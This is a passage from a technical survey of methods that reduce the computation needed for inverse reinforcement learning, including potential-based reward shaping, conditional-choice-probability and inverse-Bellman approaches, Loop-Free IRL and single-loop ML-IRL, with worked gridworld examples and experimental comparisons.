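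Cooke, Klyne and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Computationally Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Reward Shaping*, look for the potential that minimises this bound. They start from a reward that already explains the demonstrator's behaviour, and assume they also have a second set of trajectories in which the agent acted at random. They estimate V from the demonstrations and Q_rand from the random trajectories.

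Shaping lowers both quantities by Φ(s) and leaves the gap Δ(s) unchanged. With k fixed at 1, an infinite horizon and the maximum taken over all states, the task is to make

(Q_rand(s, a) − Φ(s)) · (V(s) − Φ(s)) / Δ(s)²

as small as possible. The numerator is a quadratic in Φ(s), and setting its derivative to zero gives the midpoint:

Φ(s) = [ max Q_rand(s, a) + V(s) ] / 2,

where the maximum runs over actions.

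Cooke and colleagues tested this potential in a deterministic 5 by 5 gridworld, which is small enough to solve exactly but still takes DQN tens of thousands of steps. They fixed a reward, solved for the optimal policy by value iteration, and computed the potential from simulated returns. They also ran maximum entropy IRL on the optimal policy to recover a reward. The original, shaped and maximum entropy rewards all have the same optimal policy. They then trained DQN on each reward for 50,000 steps with each of 500 random seeds, and scored every run by the original reward.

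DQN reached the optimal return sooner with the shaped reward than with the original. With the maximum entropy reward, the agent got stuck in one state instead of reaching the goal. A reward recovered by IRL can therefore explain the demonstrator perfectly and still be of little use for training a new agent with a practical algorithm such as DQN.

This method is only a first step toward reducing the computation IRL needs, and Cooke and colleagues say they have not solved that problem. It shapes the reward once, after an IRL algorithm has already found it, so it does not speed up the search for that reward. The experiment also uses the true V, and they acknowledge that an agent that knows V has no planning left to do. They hope a future algorithm will update the potential inside the IRL loop from its current estimates. That algorithm would also need the random trajectories, which ordinary IRL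 does not.

Another limitation is that the experiment shaped the original reward, not the one that IRL recovered. It is therefore unknown whether the same potential formula would have allowed DQN to succeed on the maximum entropy reward.

### A problem in the derivation

The midpoint formula does not follow from the bound. The minimum of that quadratic is never positive, and a logarithm needs a positive argument. The three-state example shows the difficulty:

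| State | Best Q_rand | V | Proposed Φ | Q_rand − Φ | V − Φ | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.818 | 0.9 | 0.859 | −0.041 | 0.041 | −0.0017 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In every environment, the bound is undefined at the potential that supposedly minimises it. That potential is the midpoint between the best Q_rand and V, so the two factors for the best action have equal size and opposite signs, or are both zero. For any other action, the first factor is no higher.

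Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan's theorem assumes that no reward is negative. Their proof needs this to place the total reward of each random continuation between 0 and V, which limits its variance to at most Q_rand · V. The bound uses this product in place of the variance, which cannot be negative. The proposed shaping breaks the assumption because, in the three-state example, it gives a reward of −0.086 for staying in A and −0.1 for staying in B.

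The argument fails even when its assumption that no shaped reward is negative holds. In a task with a single reward at a goal, an agent that starts in state s and never reaches the goal collects a total shaped reward of −Φ(s). Under the assumption, this total cannot be negative, so Φ(s) must be zero or less wherever the agent can fail to reach the goal. Within that range, both factors in the bound shrink as Φ rises, so the bound is smallest at Φ = 0, which means no shaping.

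Shaping does not change the effective horizon either, provided that the potential is zero when the episode ends. Greedy Over Random Policy compares total rewards up to the end of the episode, and shaping lowers all of them by the same Φ(s), so the algorithm makes the same choices from the same samples. An appendix by Laidlaw and colleagues gives a more general variance limit, (β − Q_rand)(Q_rand − α), where α and β are the lowest and highest possible totals. Shaping shifts all three quantities by the same amount, so this limit does not change. The modest correlations for shaped gridworlds presumably come from potentials that were not zero when the episode ended, or from loose computed bounds.

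DQN did learn faster, regardless of the derivation. A simpler explanation is that the midpoint is close to V, and any potential that close should make the early learning signal more informative. The midpoint differs from V by only half the distance between V and the best Q_rand, which in the three-state example is 0.041 in A and zero in B. Cooke and colleagues did not compare the midpoint with V alone or with Q_rand alone, so the experiment is not evidence that the midpoint is a particularly good choice.

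### Why a constant offset matters

Adding the same constant to the potential of every non-terminal state leaves the ranking of those states unchanged, but it can determine whether an agent learns anything. Müller and Kudenko (2025) showed this in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, using a 25 by 25 grid and setting the potential to the value function (Φ = V), which is ideal in theory. When all Q-values started at 1 or at −1, the agent had not converged after 100,000 steps. When they started at 0, it converged quickly, although its performance took much longer to settle.

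The initial Q-values matter because the shaped reward is zero for an optimal action and negative for any other. If they start at 1, every action turns out worse than its estimate, so the agent has to try all of them repeatedly. If they start at −1, even a poor action looks better than the untried ones, and the agent keeps repeating it. Müller and Kudenko argue for starting them just below zero, so that an optimal action stands out the first time the agent tries it.

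Neural networks make it hard to set the starting Q-values, so they adjust the potential instead. For a starting value Q₀ and a usual reward of r per step, they add

[ (1 − γ)Q₀ − r ] / (γ − 1)

to the potential of every non-terminal state. If r is zero, this is simply −Q₀. In Wiewiora's terms, the unshaped learner would then start from Φ(s) itself, with the network's arbitrary starting level removed. In a second set of grid experiments, which used the distance to the goal as the potential, they tried starting values of −1, 0 and 1. With a reward only at the goal, the agent converged within 250,000 steps only when the offset matched the starting value.

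With a reward of −1 per step, the discount of 0.95 used in the experiments, and Q-values starting at zero, the correction lowers the potential by 20. The potential still has to be zero when an episode ends, so as a side effect the agent gets a bonus of nearly 20 for ending the episode anywhere, even by running out of time. Some runs converged very quickly, while others got stuck returning to a state where an earlier episode had timed out. In Mountain Car, a standard test in which a weak car has to rock its way out of a valley, the correction for a reward of −1 per step worked well and gave the best policies.

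An IRL loop would face this problem with each new candidate reward. The outer updates can change the reward's average level as well as its shape, so an offset that works for one candidate may stall the solver on the next. Value iteration with a full table avoids this problem because it updates every action in every state, whatever the starting values.

### Shaping that stays in the reported reward

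A method that uses the shaped reward only inside the solver can discard the shaping term afterwards and report the original candidate reward. Apart from differences due to solver error, the outer loop goes through the same candidates and returns the same reward with less computation. In maximum entropy IRL, for instance, the gradient stays the same because shaping leaves the soft-optimal policy unchanged.

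Cooke and colleagues, by contrast, include the shaping in their final reward estimate, as γ times the average potential of the next state, minus Φ(s). This reward is equivalent to the original in the environment where they computed it. But the average uses that environment's transition probabilities, and the potential contains its optimal values, so if the transitions change, the stored numbers may no longer be shaping of any kind. Storing Φ separately avoids this with almost no extra work, since anyone who wants the original reward can leave the term out. Some adversarial IRL methods also learn a separate shaping term.

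Supplying a potential with the reward can be useful. In 2000, Ng and Russell asked whether IRL could recover "easy" rewards, from which a new agent learns quickly. Sapora and colleagues point out that standard methods do not recover such rewards, because shaping has no effect on how well a reward fits the demonstrations.

Their own method first recovers a reward and then searches for a potential to add to it. It makes many random variations of the potential, trains agents with them, and moves towards the variations that speed up training. On simulated control tasks, this worked better than using the critic of a strong policy as the potential. The search requires many training runs, so it saves computation only if people will train on the recovered reward repeatedly, and it does not reduce the computation needed for the IRL loop.

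### When shaping changes the answer

The guarantee applies to exact solutions. A neural network usually cannot represent every value function, and with shaping it has to fit Q − Φ instead of Q, which may be harder. Suppose a network gives the same outputs for states A and B, and its training data contain "go" only in B and "stay" only in A. If it is fitted to the optimal Q-values, its value is 1 for "go" and 0.81 for "stay", so the agent chooses correctly. With a potential of 10 on B and 0 elsewhere, the same data give −9 for "go" and 0.81 for "stay", so the agent never moves. An IRL method that received this policy from its solver would wrongly reject the candidate reward as an explanation of the demonstrator's behavior.

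The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that Wiewiora's equivalence also depends on storing values in a table. With a neural network, shaping and a warm start become different methods, and either can fail without the other. Wiewiora suggested that shaping might have an advantage in this case because it can use any function of the state as a potential, including one that the agent's own representation could not express.

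Weight decay, which pulls a network's parameters towards zero during training, tends to pull the estimate of Q − Φ towards zero and hence the implied estimate of Q towards Φ. The potential Φ then affects the final estimate of Q as well as the starting point.

If the outer loop penalises the reward, leaving shaping in the candidate can change the reward the method recovers. Suppose the method fits a weight w for entering G and penalises the sum of squared rewards. Without shaping, the penalty is w² and pulls w towards 0. If the optimal values of the original reward remain in the candidate as a potential, entering G gives w − 1, so the penalty becomes (w − 1)² plus a constant and pulls w towards 1. The method then recovers a different reward, even though the demonstrations and the set of rewards that explain them are the same. It therefore has to remove the shaping before computing any penalty.

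Hints that are not based on potentials can change the optimal policy, as the circling bicycle rider illustrates. *Reinforcement Learning* also describes potentials that depend on both state and action, which allow more detailed advice. They lower each Q-value by Φ(s, a), which can change the ranking of actions, so the agent has to add Φ(s, a) back before choosing one. If a reported reward still includes this kind of shaping term, it may no longer explain the demonstrator's behavior.

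An arbitrary hint can still be used without changing the optimal policy. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a 2015 method that treats the hint as a reward, learns the corresponding value function, and uses that function as a potential. This adds a second learning problem to each inner problem.

### Hints in place of demonstrations

Shaping rewards can also reduce the number of demonstrations a learner needs. In *Imitation Learning with Demonstrations and Shaping Rewards*, Judah, Fern and colleagues (2014) consider a teacher who can easily write down rules of thumb, such as avoiding collisions and staying on the road, and uses demonstrations to convey the rest, such as which lane to prefer. The rules do not have to be potential-based, and some may be wrong.

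Their algorithm, SHAIL, finds the policy with the highest total hint reward among those that agree with the demonstrations almost as well as the best imitator does. The demonstrations define the task, as the reward does in ordinary shaping, so they take priority wherever the hint conflicts with them.

Judah and colleagues prove a bound for a simplified case with a finite set of policies and a learner that matches every demonstration. With probability at least 1 − δ, the chance that the learned policy departs from the teacher's somewhere along a trajectory is at most

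(1/N) · ln(M/δ),

where N is the number of demonstrations and M is the number of policies that the hint ranks at least as high as the teacher's. Without a hint, M is the number of all policies. For a million policies, an error of 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the bound calls for 169 demonstrations. A hint that leaves a thousand policies in contention reduces this to 100. A misleading hint cannot make the bound worse than having none, because M never exceeds the total.

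In tests on driving, pole balancing and handwriting recognition, simple hints substantially reduced the number of demonstrations SHAIL needed, even when the hints sometimes contradicted the demonstrator. However, computation increases because SHAIL has to search for the right balance between hints and demonstrations, and each balance it tries requires another round of reinforcement learning in a simulator. It also returns a policy and no reward, so it doesn't show what the demonstrator was trying to achieve.

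## Computing the reward directly from the demonstrator's policy

Shaping makes each planning problem easier, but the loop still solves one for every candidate reward. Another group of methods avoids the loop by working backwards. Going from a reward to its values takes many sweeps over the states. Going from values back to the reward takes one subtraction for each state and action, because the formula for Q, known as the Bellman equation, rearranges to

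r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ · E[V(s′)].

On Abbeel and Ng's grid, this inverse Bellman step takes 65,536 subtractions, while solving a single planning problem takes 45 million updates. IRL would therefore need very little computation if the demonstrator's Q-values were known. If the demonstrator is soft-optimal, its demonstrations contain most of the information needed to work out the Q-values, although they do not contain the Q-values themselves.

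### What action frequencies reveal

The economists Hotz and Miller published the key observation in 1993. A soft-optimal policy picks action a with probability exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)), so V cancels when we compare two actions in the same state:

Q(s, a) − Q(s, b) = log π(a|s) − log π(b|s).

Economists call these probabilities conditional choice probabilities. With enough data, one can estimate them by counting how often the demonstrator takes each action in each state. Suppose the demonstrator in the three-state example chooses "go" with probability 0.8 in A and 0.9 in B. The Q-value of going then exceeds that of staying by log 4 = 1.39 in A and by log 9 = 2.20 in B. Calculating these differences doesn't require proposing a reward or solving a planning problem.

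Computing the reward also requires a number V(s) for each state. Any choice of V gives a reward that explains the demonstrator's policy, so the methods below differ mainly in how they choose V.

The easiest choice, V = 0, gives log π again. In the example, this reward is −0.22 for going from A, −1.61 for staying there, −0.11 for going from B and −2.30 for staying there. It only restates the policy, but it is enough for comparing policies in the original environment. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) proves that the difference in value between any two policies is the same under log π as under the true reward, as long as the transitions and the discount stay the same. For example, staying in B forever is worth −23.0 under log π and going is worth −0.1, so going is better by 22.9. Every other reward that produces this demonstrator's policy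 gives the same difference.

### Fixing the reward of one action

For other purposes, a researcher can fix the reward of one "anchor" action in each state, as economists usually do. Kang explains how this determines everything else. Suppose that "stay" has a reward of zero. Its Bellman equation then contains no unknown reward, and since staying leaves the agent where it is, the equation reads

V(s) + log π(stay|s) = γ · V(s).

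The left-hand side is Q(s, stay), written in terms of the policy. Solving for V gives V(s) = −log π(stay|s) / (1 − γ), which is 16.1 in A and 23.0 in B. With V(G) = 0, the inverse Bellman step gives the remaining rewards:

- log 0.9 + 23.0 = 22.9 for going from B,
- log 0.8 + 16.1 − 0.9 · 23.0 = −4.85 for going from A.

These numbers look extreme for a demonstrator who tends to walk towards G. The first is large because waiting one step in B loses only a tenth of the value of being there. The demonstrator's choices imply that waiting is worse than going by 2.20, so entering G must be worth about ten times that. The second is negative because B is now so attractive that a soft-optimal agent would leave A 88% of the time if leaving had a reward of zero. The demonstrator leaves only 80% of the time, and this gap of eight percentage points is enough to lower the reward from 0 to −4.85.

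The results are also sensitive to errors in the estimated policy. If a small sample puts the probability of staying in B at 0.05 instead of 0.1, the two rewards become 29.9 and −11.1. The table shows the effect of this error under four normalisations. Where the reward changes, the figure after the arrow is computed from the wrong estimate.

| Normalisation | Go from A | Stay in A | Go from B | Stay in B |
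|---|---|---|---|---|
| V = 0 | −0.22 | −1.61 | −0.11 → −0.05 | −2.30 → −3.00 |
| "Stay" has reward 0 | −4.85 → −11.1 | 0 | 22.9 → 29.9 | 0 |
| "Go" has reward 0 | 0 | −1.58 | 0 | −2.29 → −2.99 |
| The two actions average 0 | 1.26 → 1.22 | −1.26 → −1.22 | 2.08 → 2.72 | −2.08 → −2.72 |

Before the error is introduced, all four rows give the same soft-optimal policy. The error affects the second row most because its V adds up the logarithm of the anchor action's probability along a path on which the agent repeats that action. The agent in B stays there forever, so an error of 0.69 in the logarithm enters at every step, and the discounted sum is 0.69/(1 − 0.9) = 6.9. At a discount of 0.99 it would be 69. With "go" as the anchor, the path ends after at most two steps, so the error does not accumulate. The factor 1/(1 − γ) in this literature's error bounds is therefore a worst case, and the normalisation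 determines how close a problem comes to it.

But if staying has a true reward of zero and going does not, fixing "go" at zero gives a precise estimate of the wrong reward. A researcher who knows that "stay" is the right anchor needs more data to get a precise estimate. With n recorded visits to B, the standard error of the reward for entering G is about 30/√n, so reducing it to 1 takes about 900 visits.

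### Classification followed by regression

Counting works only when the demonstrator visits every state often. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* replaces the counts and the table of values with ordinary machine learning tools, in a method called GenPQR. It also allows a wider range of normalisations. The user supplies a reference policy μ and a number g(s) for each state, and requires the average reward under μ to equal g(s). An anchor action is the special case in which μ always picks that action. The method has three steps:

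1. Train a classifier to predict the demonstrator's action from the state, and take the logarithm of its probabilities.
2. Treat log π − g as a reward, and estimate the Q-values of an agent that follows μ.
3. Subtract from each Q-value the average Q-value under μ in the same state, and add g(s).

In the three-state example, if μ always stays and g = 0, the second step gives −23.0 for staying in B and −0.1 for going. The difference is still 22.9.

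The second step only evaluates a fixed policy, so it doesn't search for the best action. GenPQR can do it with a series of regressions, each predicting log π − g plus γ times the previous regression's estimate for the recorded next state. Whether "a few" regressions are enough depends on the discount. GenPQR needs as many regressions as value iteration needs sweeps to solve one planning problem, which is 688 at a discount of 0.99, but it runs them once instead of once per candidate reward.

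The paper bounds the error in the recovered reward by

√C · [ error in Q + (1 + γ√C′/(1 − γ)) · error in log π ].

C is the largest ratio of μ(a|s) to π(a|s), and C′ measures how well the data cover the states that an agent following μ would reach. In the example, C is 10 if μ always stays, because the demonstrator stays in B only one time in ten. If μ always goes, C is 1.25. The bound is therefore larger when the normalisation relies on actions the demonstrator rarely takes, and it also includes the factor 1/(1 − γ).

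GenPQR's predecessor, DeepPQR (2020), learns the value of the anchor only from transitions in which the demonstrator took the anchor action. In simulations with 200 trajectories and an anchor that made up 16% of actions, GenPQR had a mean squared reward error of 0.91, against 2.60 for DeepPQR. With 2,500 trajectories and an anchor that made up 25% of actions, the errors were closer, at 0.60 for GenPQR and 0.70 for DeepPQR. The gap widened as the number of actions grew, and at 40 actions DeepPQR's error was above 4 while GenPQR's was below 0.5, because GenPQR's regressions learn from transitions of every action.

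The normalisation can also come from data. Suppose one hospital dataset records patients' conditions and treatments, and another records conditions and outcomes but not treatments. If doctors follow the same policy in both, the second dataset gives the average reward in each condition, which can serve as g with μ = π. In a simulation with 20 actions, GenPQR's error was 0.44 with an anchor action and 0.21 with 5,000 trajectories like those in the second dataset. The outcomes help because they are direct evidence about the reward, which demonstrations alone do not provide.

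To quantify the uncertainty in a particular estimate, van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, derive confidence intervals for quantities that depend on the reward, such as the value of an untried policy or the value the agent would obtain by adapting if some actions were removed. Flexible classifiers accept some bias to reduce noise, and that bias carries over to anything computed from them. The paper's correction removes the leading effect of errors in the estimated policy and transitions, leaving an error of order 1/√n for n trajectories. The theory assumes a soft-optimal demonstrator, a known discount and a minimum probability for every action. The intervals account only for sampling error, so the true reward can still lie well outside them if the normalisation is wrong.

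### Fitting a reward with a fixed form

The inverse Bellman step returns a separate number for every state and action. Many researchers instead want a reward with a fixed form, such as a weighted sum of features. They must still search over the weights, but Hotz and Miller showed how to evaluate each candidate without planning. Their method assumes that, after its first action, the agent follows the demonstrator's estimated policy. For the correct reward, this assumption introduces no error of its own, because the demonstrator's policy is the soft-optimal continuation. For any other candidate, the resulting values are approximate.

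With the continuation fixed, the values solve a linear system:

V = (I − γP)⁻¹ · (average reward under π + entropy of π).

P holds the transition probabilities under the demonstrator's policy, and the entropy term is the average of −log π in each state. The candidate reward appears only in the second factor, so a program can invert the matrix once and reuse the inverse for every candidate. The softmax of the resulting Q-values then gives a policy to compare with the data.

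Sharma, Kitani and Groeger (2017) brought this method from economics into machine learning as CCP-IRL, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Choice Probabilities*. On gridworlds with random wind and 32 cells per side, 50 updates took 584 seconds with maximum entropy IRL and 271 with CCP-IRL, which was about twice as fast. With 128 cells per side, they took 15,062 and 3,119 seconds, making CCP-IRL about five times faster. CCP-IRL was four to six times faster on Objectworld, a grid of coloured objects where a neural network represents the reward, which is a nonlinear function of the distances to the objects. Raising the discount factor made maximum entropy IRL much slower but hardly affected CCP-IRL's running time.

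The saving depends on how many candidates share the initial work. According to Sharma and colleagues, the inversion takes |S|^2.4 operations. On Abbeel and Ng's grid, this would be about 13 billion, ten times as many as the nested loop needs for 30 candidates. If the reward is linear in the features, the inversion can be replaced by computing the discounted total of each feature, and of the entropy, under the demonstrator's policy. With 64 features, this takes 65 policy evaluations, each requiring about as much computation as one planning problem, so the method would save computation only after 65 candidates.

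In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates*, Sanghvi, Usami and colleagues (2021) obtained much larger speed-ups. CCP-IRL still simulates each candidate's policy forward to predict its feature totals. Sanghvi and colleagues instead compute in advance how often the demonstrator's policy would visit each state after every possible first step, so the values and the gradient can be computed by matrix multiplication. On Objectworld with 64 cells per side, training time fell from 10,699 seconds to 104. Across their five settings, the speed-up ranged from 13 to 103 times. The table of visits has |S|²|A| entries, which is more than a billion for Abbeel and Ng's grid.

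Both groups found that the faster method needs more demonstrations. Sharma and colleagues needed about 40 trajectories on Objectworld to match the demonstrator, compared with about 20 for maximum entropy IRL. Sanghvi and colleagues explain that maximum entropy IRL with a linear reward uses only the feature totals from the demonstrations. In a grid with three features (path, obstacle and goal), a few trajectories are enough to estimate these totals well, even if they miss most states. The conditional choice method needs the action probabilities in every state, and with few trajectories it recovered clearly worse rewards on this grid. On a version of Mountain Car with a separate feature for each of 10,000 states, maximum entropy IRL lost this advantage, and all methods did poorly until they had about 400 trajectories.

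Economists have a partial remedy, the nested pseudo-likelihood algorithm. It replaces the demonstrator's estimated policy with the policy fitted in the first round, then fits the weights again. If the first estimate is close enough to the truth, repeating this gives the same answer as the nested loop, usually in fewer than ten rounds. In Sanghvi and colleagues' tests, the algorithm was 7 to 31 times faster than maximum entropy IRL. It still did poorly on the three-feature grid when data were scarce, so refinement could not make up for a bad first estimate.

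### Learning the Q-values

Some methods skip the separate policy estimate and train a Q-function directly. One is GLADIUS, published by Kang, Yoganarasimhan and others in 2025. Its training loss has two parts. The first is the negative log-likelihood of the demonstrator's actions under the softmax of Q, which determines the differences in Q between actions. The second is the squared error in the Bellman equation for the anchor action, which determines the level of Q in each state. Neither part contains an unknown reward, so the method needs no outer search over rewards.

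The second part is hard to compute because the Bellman equation involves the average value of the next state, while a recording shows only the one state that followed. Suppose that an action leads with equal probability to states worth 0 and 10, and the discount is 0.9. Even a perfect Q-value is then off by 4.5 in either direction on every recorded transition, for an average squared error of 20.25. Training can reduce this error by wrongly assigning the two next states equal values, and more data do not fix the problem. GLADIUS trains a second function to predict the average value of the next state, and uses it to subtract the part of the squared error that comes from chance. The same function supplies the E[V(s′)] used in the inverse Bellman step, so the method never estimates transition probabilities. Kang's convergence guarantee requires well-behaved function classes, such as linear models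 with sufficiently varied features or very wide neural networks.

IQ-Learn, which Garg and colleagues introduced in 2021, also trains a Q-function and computes the reward from it. Its objective is the demonstrator's average implied reward, minus (1 − γ) times the soft value of the starting state, minus a penalty on the square of the implied reward. Kang shows that the sum of the first two terms equals the log-likelihood of the demonstrator's actions, so only the penalty affects the level of Q in each state.

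The penalty therefore acts as the normalisation. Suppose that in the three-state example the penalty is too weak to disturb the fit, and each step is weighted by how often a demonstrator starting in A takes it. The smallest rewards that explain the behaviour are then 0.04 for going from A, −1.57 for staying in A, 0.07 for going from B and −2.29 for staying in B. These are close to the values in the table row where "go" has reward 0. If the true reward comes from reaching G, IQ-Learn can match the policy perfectly and still return almost no reward for reaching it.

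Bayesian IRL returns a probability distribution over rewards instead of a single reward, and may have to evaluate thousands of candidates to do so. Bajgar and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore sample Q-values and convert each sample into a reward, which takes far less computation than planning for each sampled reward. Here the prior replaces the normalisation, because the data don't change the relative probability of two rewards that explain the behaviour equally well.

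### Loop-Free IRL

A robot arm has infinitely many possible actions, so action frequencies can't be counted, and the sum in the soft value function becomes an integral. Chen and colleagues designed Loop-Free IRL for this case. They first train a diffusion policy, a neural network that learns to remove noise added to the demonstrator's actions. Its output gives the direction in which a slightly wrong action should change to become more likely, which is the gradient of log π with respect to the action. V does not depend on the action, so with a uniform reference policy this gradient is also the gradient of Q, up to a known scale.

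The first of the method's three stages trains a Q-network to match this gradient. An extra term in the loss keeps the Q-value of each demonstrated action at least a fixed margin above those of nearby actions. A second network then estimates V without computing the integral. Its training minimises the average of exp(z) − z − 1 over actions from the reference policy, where z is the scaled difference between Q and V. Only the exact soft value minimises this average.

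A gradient over actions does not determine the level of Q in a state, so the second stage learns an offset b(s) and adds it to both Q and V. It chooses the offset by minimising the squared implied rewards, together with a penalty on the offset and a term that pulls Q towards zero in absorbing states. Every offset gives a reward that satisfies the Bellman equation, so the least-squares term is a normalisation, much like IQ-Learn's penalty. Chen and colleagues instead describe this step as enforcing consistency with the environment's dynamics.

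In the third stage, a reward network learns to predict Q(s, a) − γV(s′) on recorded transitions. Each stage runs once and leaves the earlier networks unchanged. Besides the demonstrations, the method needs recordings, collected beforehand, of the reference policy acting in the environment.

The table gives training times in hours, including the time to train the diffusion policy. The fastest competitor was AIRL, DRAIL or CLARE. AIRL and DRAIL alternate between training a classifier and training a policy, while CLARE learns from fixed recordings.

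| Task | Loop-Free IRL | Fastest competitor | IQ-Learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze (UMaze) | 0.43 | 1.38 (AIRL) | 6.88 |
| Medium maze | 1.07 | 2.65 (DRAIL) | 10.10 |
| Large maze | 1.80 | 3.05 (DRAIL) | 10.88 |
| Robot arm in a kitchen | 1.87 | 3.33 (DRAIL) | 13.72 |
| Pushing a T-shaped block | 0.62 | 1.57 (AIRL) | 8.55 |
| Robot hand turning a pen | 1.71 | 3.79 (CLARE) | 14.88 |

IQ-Learn was slow even though it has no outer search over rewards, probably because in continuous action spaces it still has to train a policy alongside Q. All methods processed the same amount of data, so the figures do not show how long each would take to reach a given quality.

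Chen and colleagues also compared the recovered rewards with the true ones on the same states and actions. Averaged over the six tasks, the Pearson correlation was 0.77 for Loop-Free IRL, 0.66 for AIRL and 0.53 for IQ-Learn. The rank correlations were 0.85, 0.74 and 0.64, in the same order. Shaping can change these correlations without changing any optimal policy, so they partly measure whether a method's normalisation suits the task.

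Removing the offset made the results worse on all the tasks tested, even though in theory the offset does not affect which policy is optimal. One possible reason is that some equivalent rewards are much harder to learn from than others, as the shaping experiments showed. Another is that, without the offset, nothing keeps the values in absorbing states near zero. The reward then contains a potential that does not vanish when the task ends, which can change the optimal policy. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

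Results also got worse when Chen and colleagues used only a half or a quarter of the demonstrations, and when they replaced the diffusion policy with a different generative model trained for equally long. Later stages cannot correct an error in the policy estimate, whereas the nested loop uses the demonstrations again at every update.

### Rare actions, unknown dynamics and inconsistent values

Actions the demonstrator rarely takes are the most serious problem for all these methods. If the true probability of staying in B is 0.1, there is a 12% chance that 20 recorded visits contain no "stay". The estimated probability is then zero, its logarithm is minus infinity, and the computed reward for entering G is infinite. A common fix is to set a minimum probability, but that minimum then determines the computed reward. With "stay" as the anchor, a minimum of 0.01 gives a reward of 46 for entering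 G, and a minimum of 0.001 gives 69.

Using more information works better. A classifier can learn from similar states in which the demonstrator did stay, and fitting a reward with a few weights combines evidence from the whole environment. A researcher with several defensible normalisations can pick one that relies on common actions. None of these methods helps if the demonstrator never makes mistakes.

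The second objection is that the method saves computation but depends on transition probabilities, which are hard to estimate. The inverse Bellman step averages over next states, and conditional choice methods in economics often estimate these averages by simulating long paths from a fitted model of the environment. Errors in the model accumulate over roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps, and Kang points out that fitting such a model gets much harder as the number of state variables grows.

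GenPQR and GLADIUS learn from recorded next states, so they need no model. But repeated regression, which GenPQR uses, can diverge, as one of Kang's examples shows. State 1 always leads to state 2, state 2 leads back to itself, and every reward is zero. The approximation has a single parameter θ and assigns the value θ to state 1 and 2θ to state 2, so θ = 0 is exactly right. But if 99% of the data come from state 1 and the discount is 0.99, the regression sets the new θ close to 0.99 · 2θ. Each round multiplies θ by about 1.94, so any initial error grows without limit. GenPQR's guarantee excludes such cases by assuming that the function class can closely represent the result of each update. GLADIUS avoids repeated regression by minimising the Bellman error directly. The problem does not arise in a small environment with known transitions, such as a road map.

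A third objection, that estimated Q-values may violate the Bellman equation, does not apply when the reward can be any function of state and action, because the inverse step defines the reward to make the equation true. The drawback is that any policy that gives every action some probability is soft-optimal for some reward, even if the demonstrator is confused or follows a fixed habit. A perfect fit is therefore no evidence that the demonstrator was pursuing the recovered reward.

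When the reward has a restricted form, the demonstrator's policy may not fit it. Suppose that only entering G can have a non-zero reward. The demonstrator who goes with probabilities 0.8 and 0.9 violates this assumption, because with "stay" at zero the inverse step gives −4.85 for going from A, when it should give zero. No weight on entering G reproduces both probabilities. The nested loop would return the weight that fits best, and the user would notice the problem only by checking the fit. The direct calculation shows where the assumption fails, although with few recorded visits −4.85 could also be sampling error.

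Even correct Q-values can lead to a slightly wrong reward if a neural network has to learn the reward computed from them, as in the third stage of Loop-Free IRL. Small errors add up over the steps of a plan, so at a discount factor of 0.99, rewards accurate to within 0.1 may give values off by 10, which is enough to reverse the ranking of two actions. Training a new agent on the recovered reward, as Chen and colleagues did for the maze and kitchen tasks, is one way to check for this, but it requires solving one of the planning problems that the method was meant to avoid.

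## Updating the reward before the policy has converged

A nested-loop method solves each planning problem fully before adjusting the reward once. A single-loop method takes one step of policy improvement, adjusts the reward, and carries the partly improved policy into the next round. On Abbeel and Ng's grid, 30 full solves at a discount of 0.99 take 20,640 sweeps over the states. A method that needs one sweep per reward update could make over 20,000 updates with the same computation. But its policy is never quite optimal for the current candidate reward, so each update uses slightly wrong information.

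### The ML-IRL algorithm

Zeng, Garcia and colleagues (2022), in *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, turned this idea into an algorithm called ML-IRL. It starts with some reward parameters θ and a policy π, and each round has six steps:

1. Compute the soft Q-values of π under the current reward. These give the return from following π after the first action, not from acting optimally.
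2. Replace π with a policy that chooses each action with probability proportional to exp Q(s, a).
3. Draw one trajectory from the demonstrations.
4. Run the new policy to get one trajectory of its own.
5. Along each trajectory, add up the discounted gradients of the reward with respect to θ. Subtract the policy's sum from the demonstrator's.
6. Add α times this difference to θ, where α is the step size.

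If the reward is linear in known features, the sums in step 5 are feature totals, and their difference is a noisy estimate of the maximum entropy gradient. The estimate is biased only because the policy's totals come from the new π instead of the soft-optimal policy for θ.

Step 1, computing exact Q-values for a fixed policy, takes about as many sweeps as value iteration unless the learner starts from the previous round's values. In their experiments, Zeng and colleagues replaced steps 1 and 2 with a few updates of soft actor-critic (SAC), a deep reinforcement learning algorithm that maximises reward plus entropy. This provides most of the saving, but their convergence guarantee assumes exact Q-values.

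### What a lagging policy does to the gradient

Suppose the candidate reward in the three-state example is a weight w for entering G, and the demonstrator goes with probability 0.8 in A and 0.9 in B. Starting from A, its discounted count of entries into G is 0.8684. When w is about 19.6, the soft-optimal policy has the same count, although it goes with probability 0.83 in A and 0.86 in B. The true gradient is therefore zero, and a nested loop would stop. But if the learner's policy still chooses at random, its count is only 0.7438. The computed gradient is the difference between the two counts, about 0.125, so the learner raises w even though it was already right.

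The bias shrinks quickly if the reward is fixed. With w held at 19.6, one exact pass through steps 1 and 2 takes the random policy slightly too far, to a count of 0.880 and a gradient of −0.012. A second pass reduces the error to below 0.001. In ML-IRL, however, the reward changes every round, so the policy has to keep adjusting to it.

Zeng and colleagues bound the lag by showing that each round multiplies the old error in Q by γ and adds at most twice the change in Q-values that the reward update can cause. If no update changes any reward by more than d, that change is at most d/(1 − γ), so the error eventually settles below 2d/(1 − γ)². This bound is 200d at a discount of 0.9 and 20,000d at 0.99, so keeping it small over long horizons requires very small reward updates.

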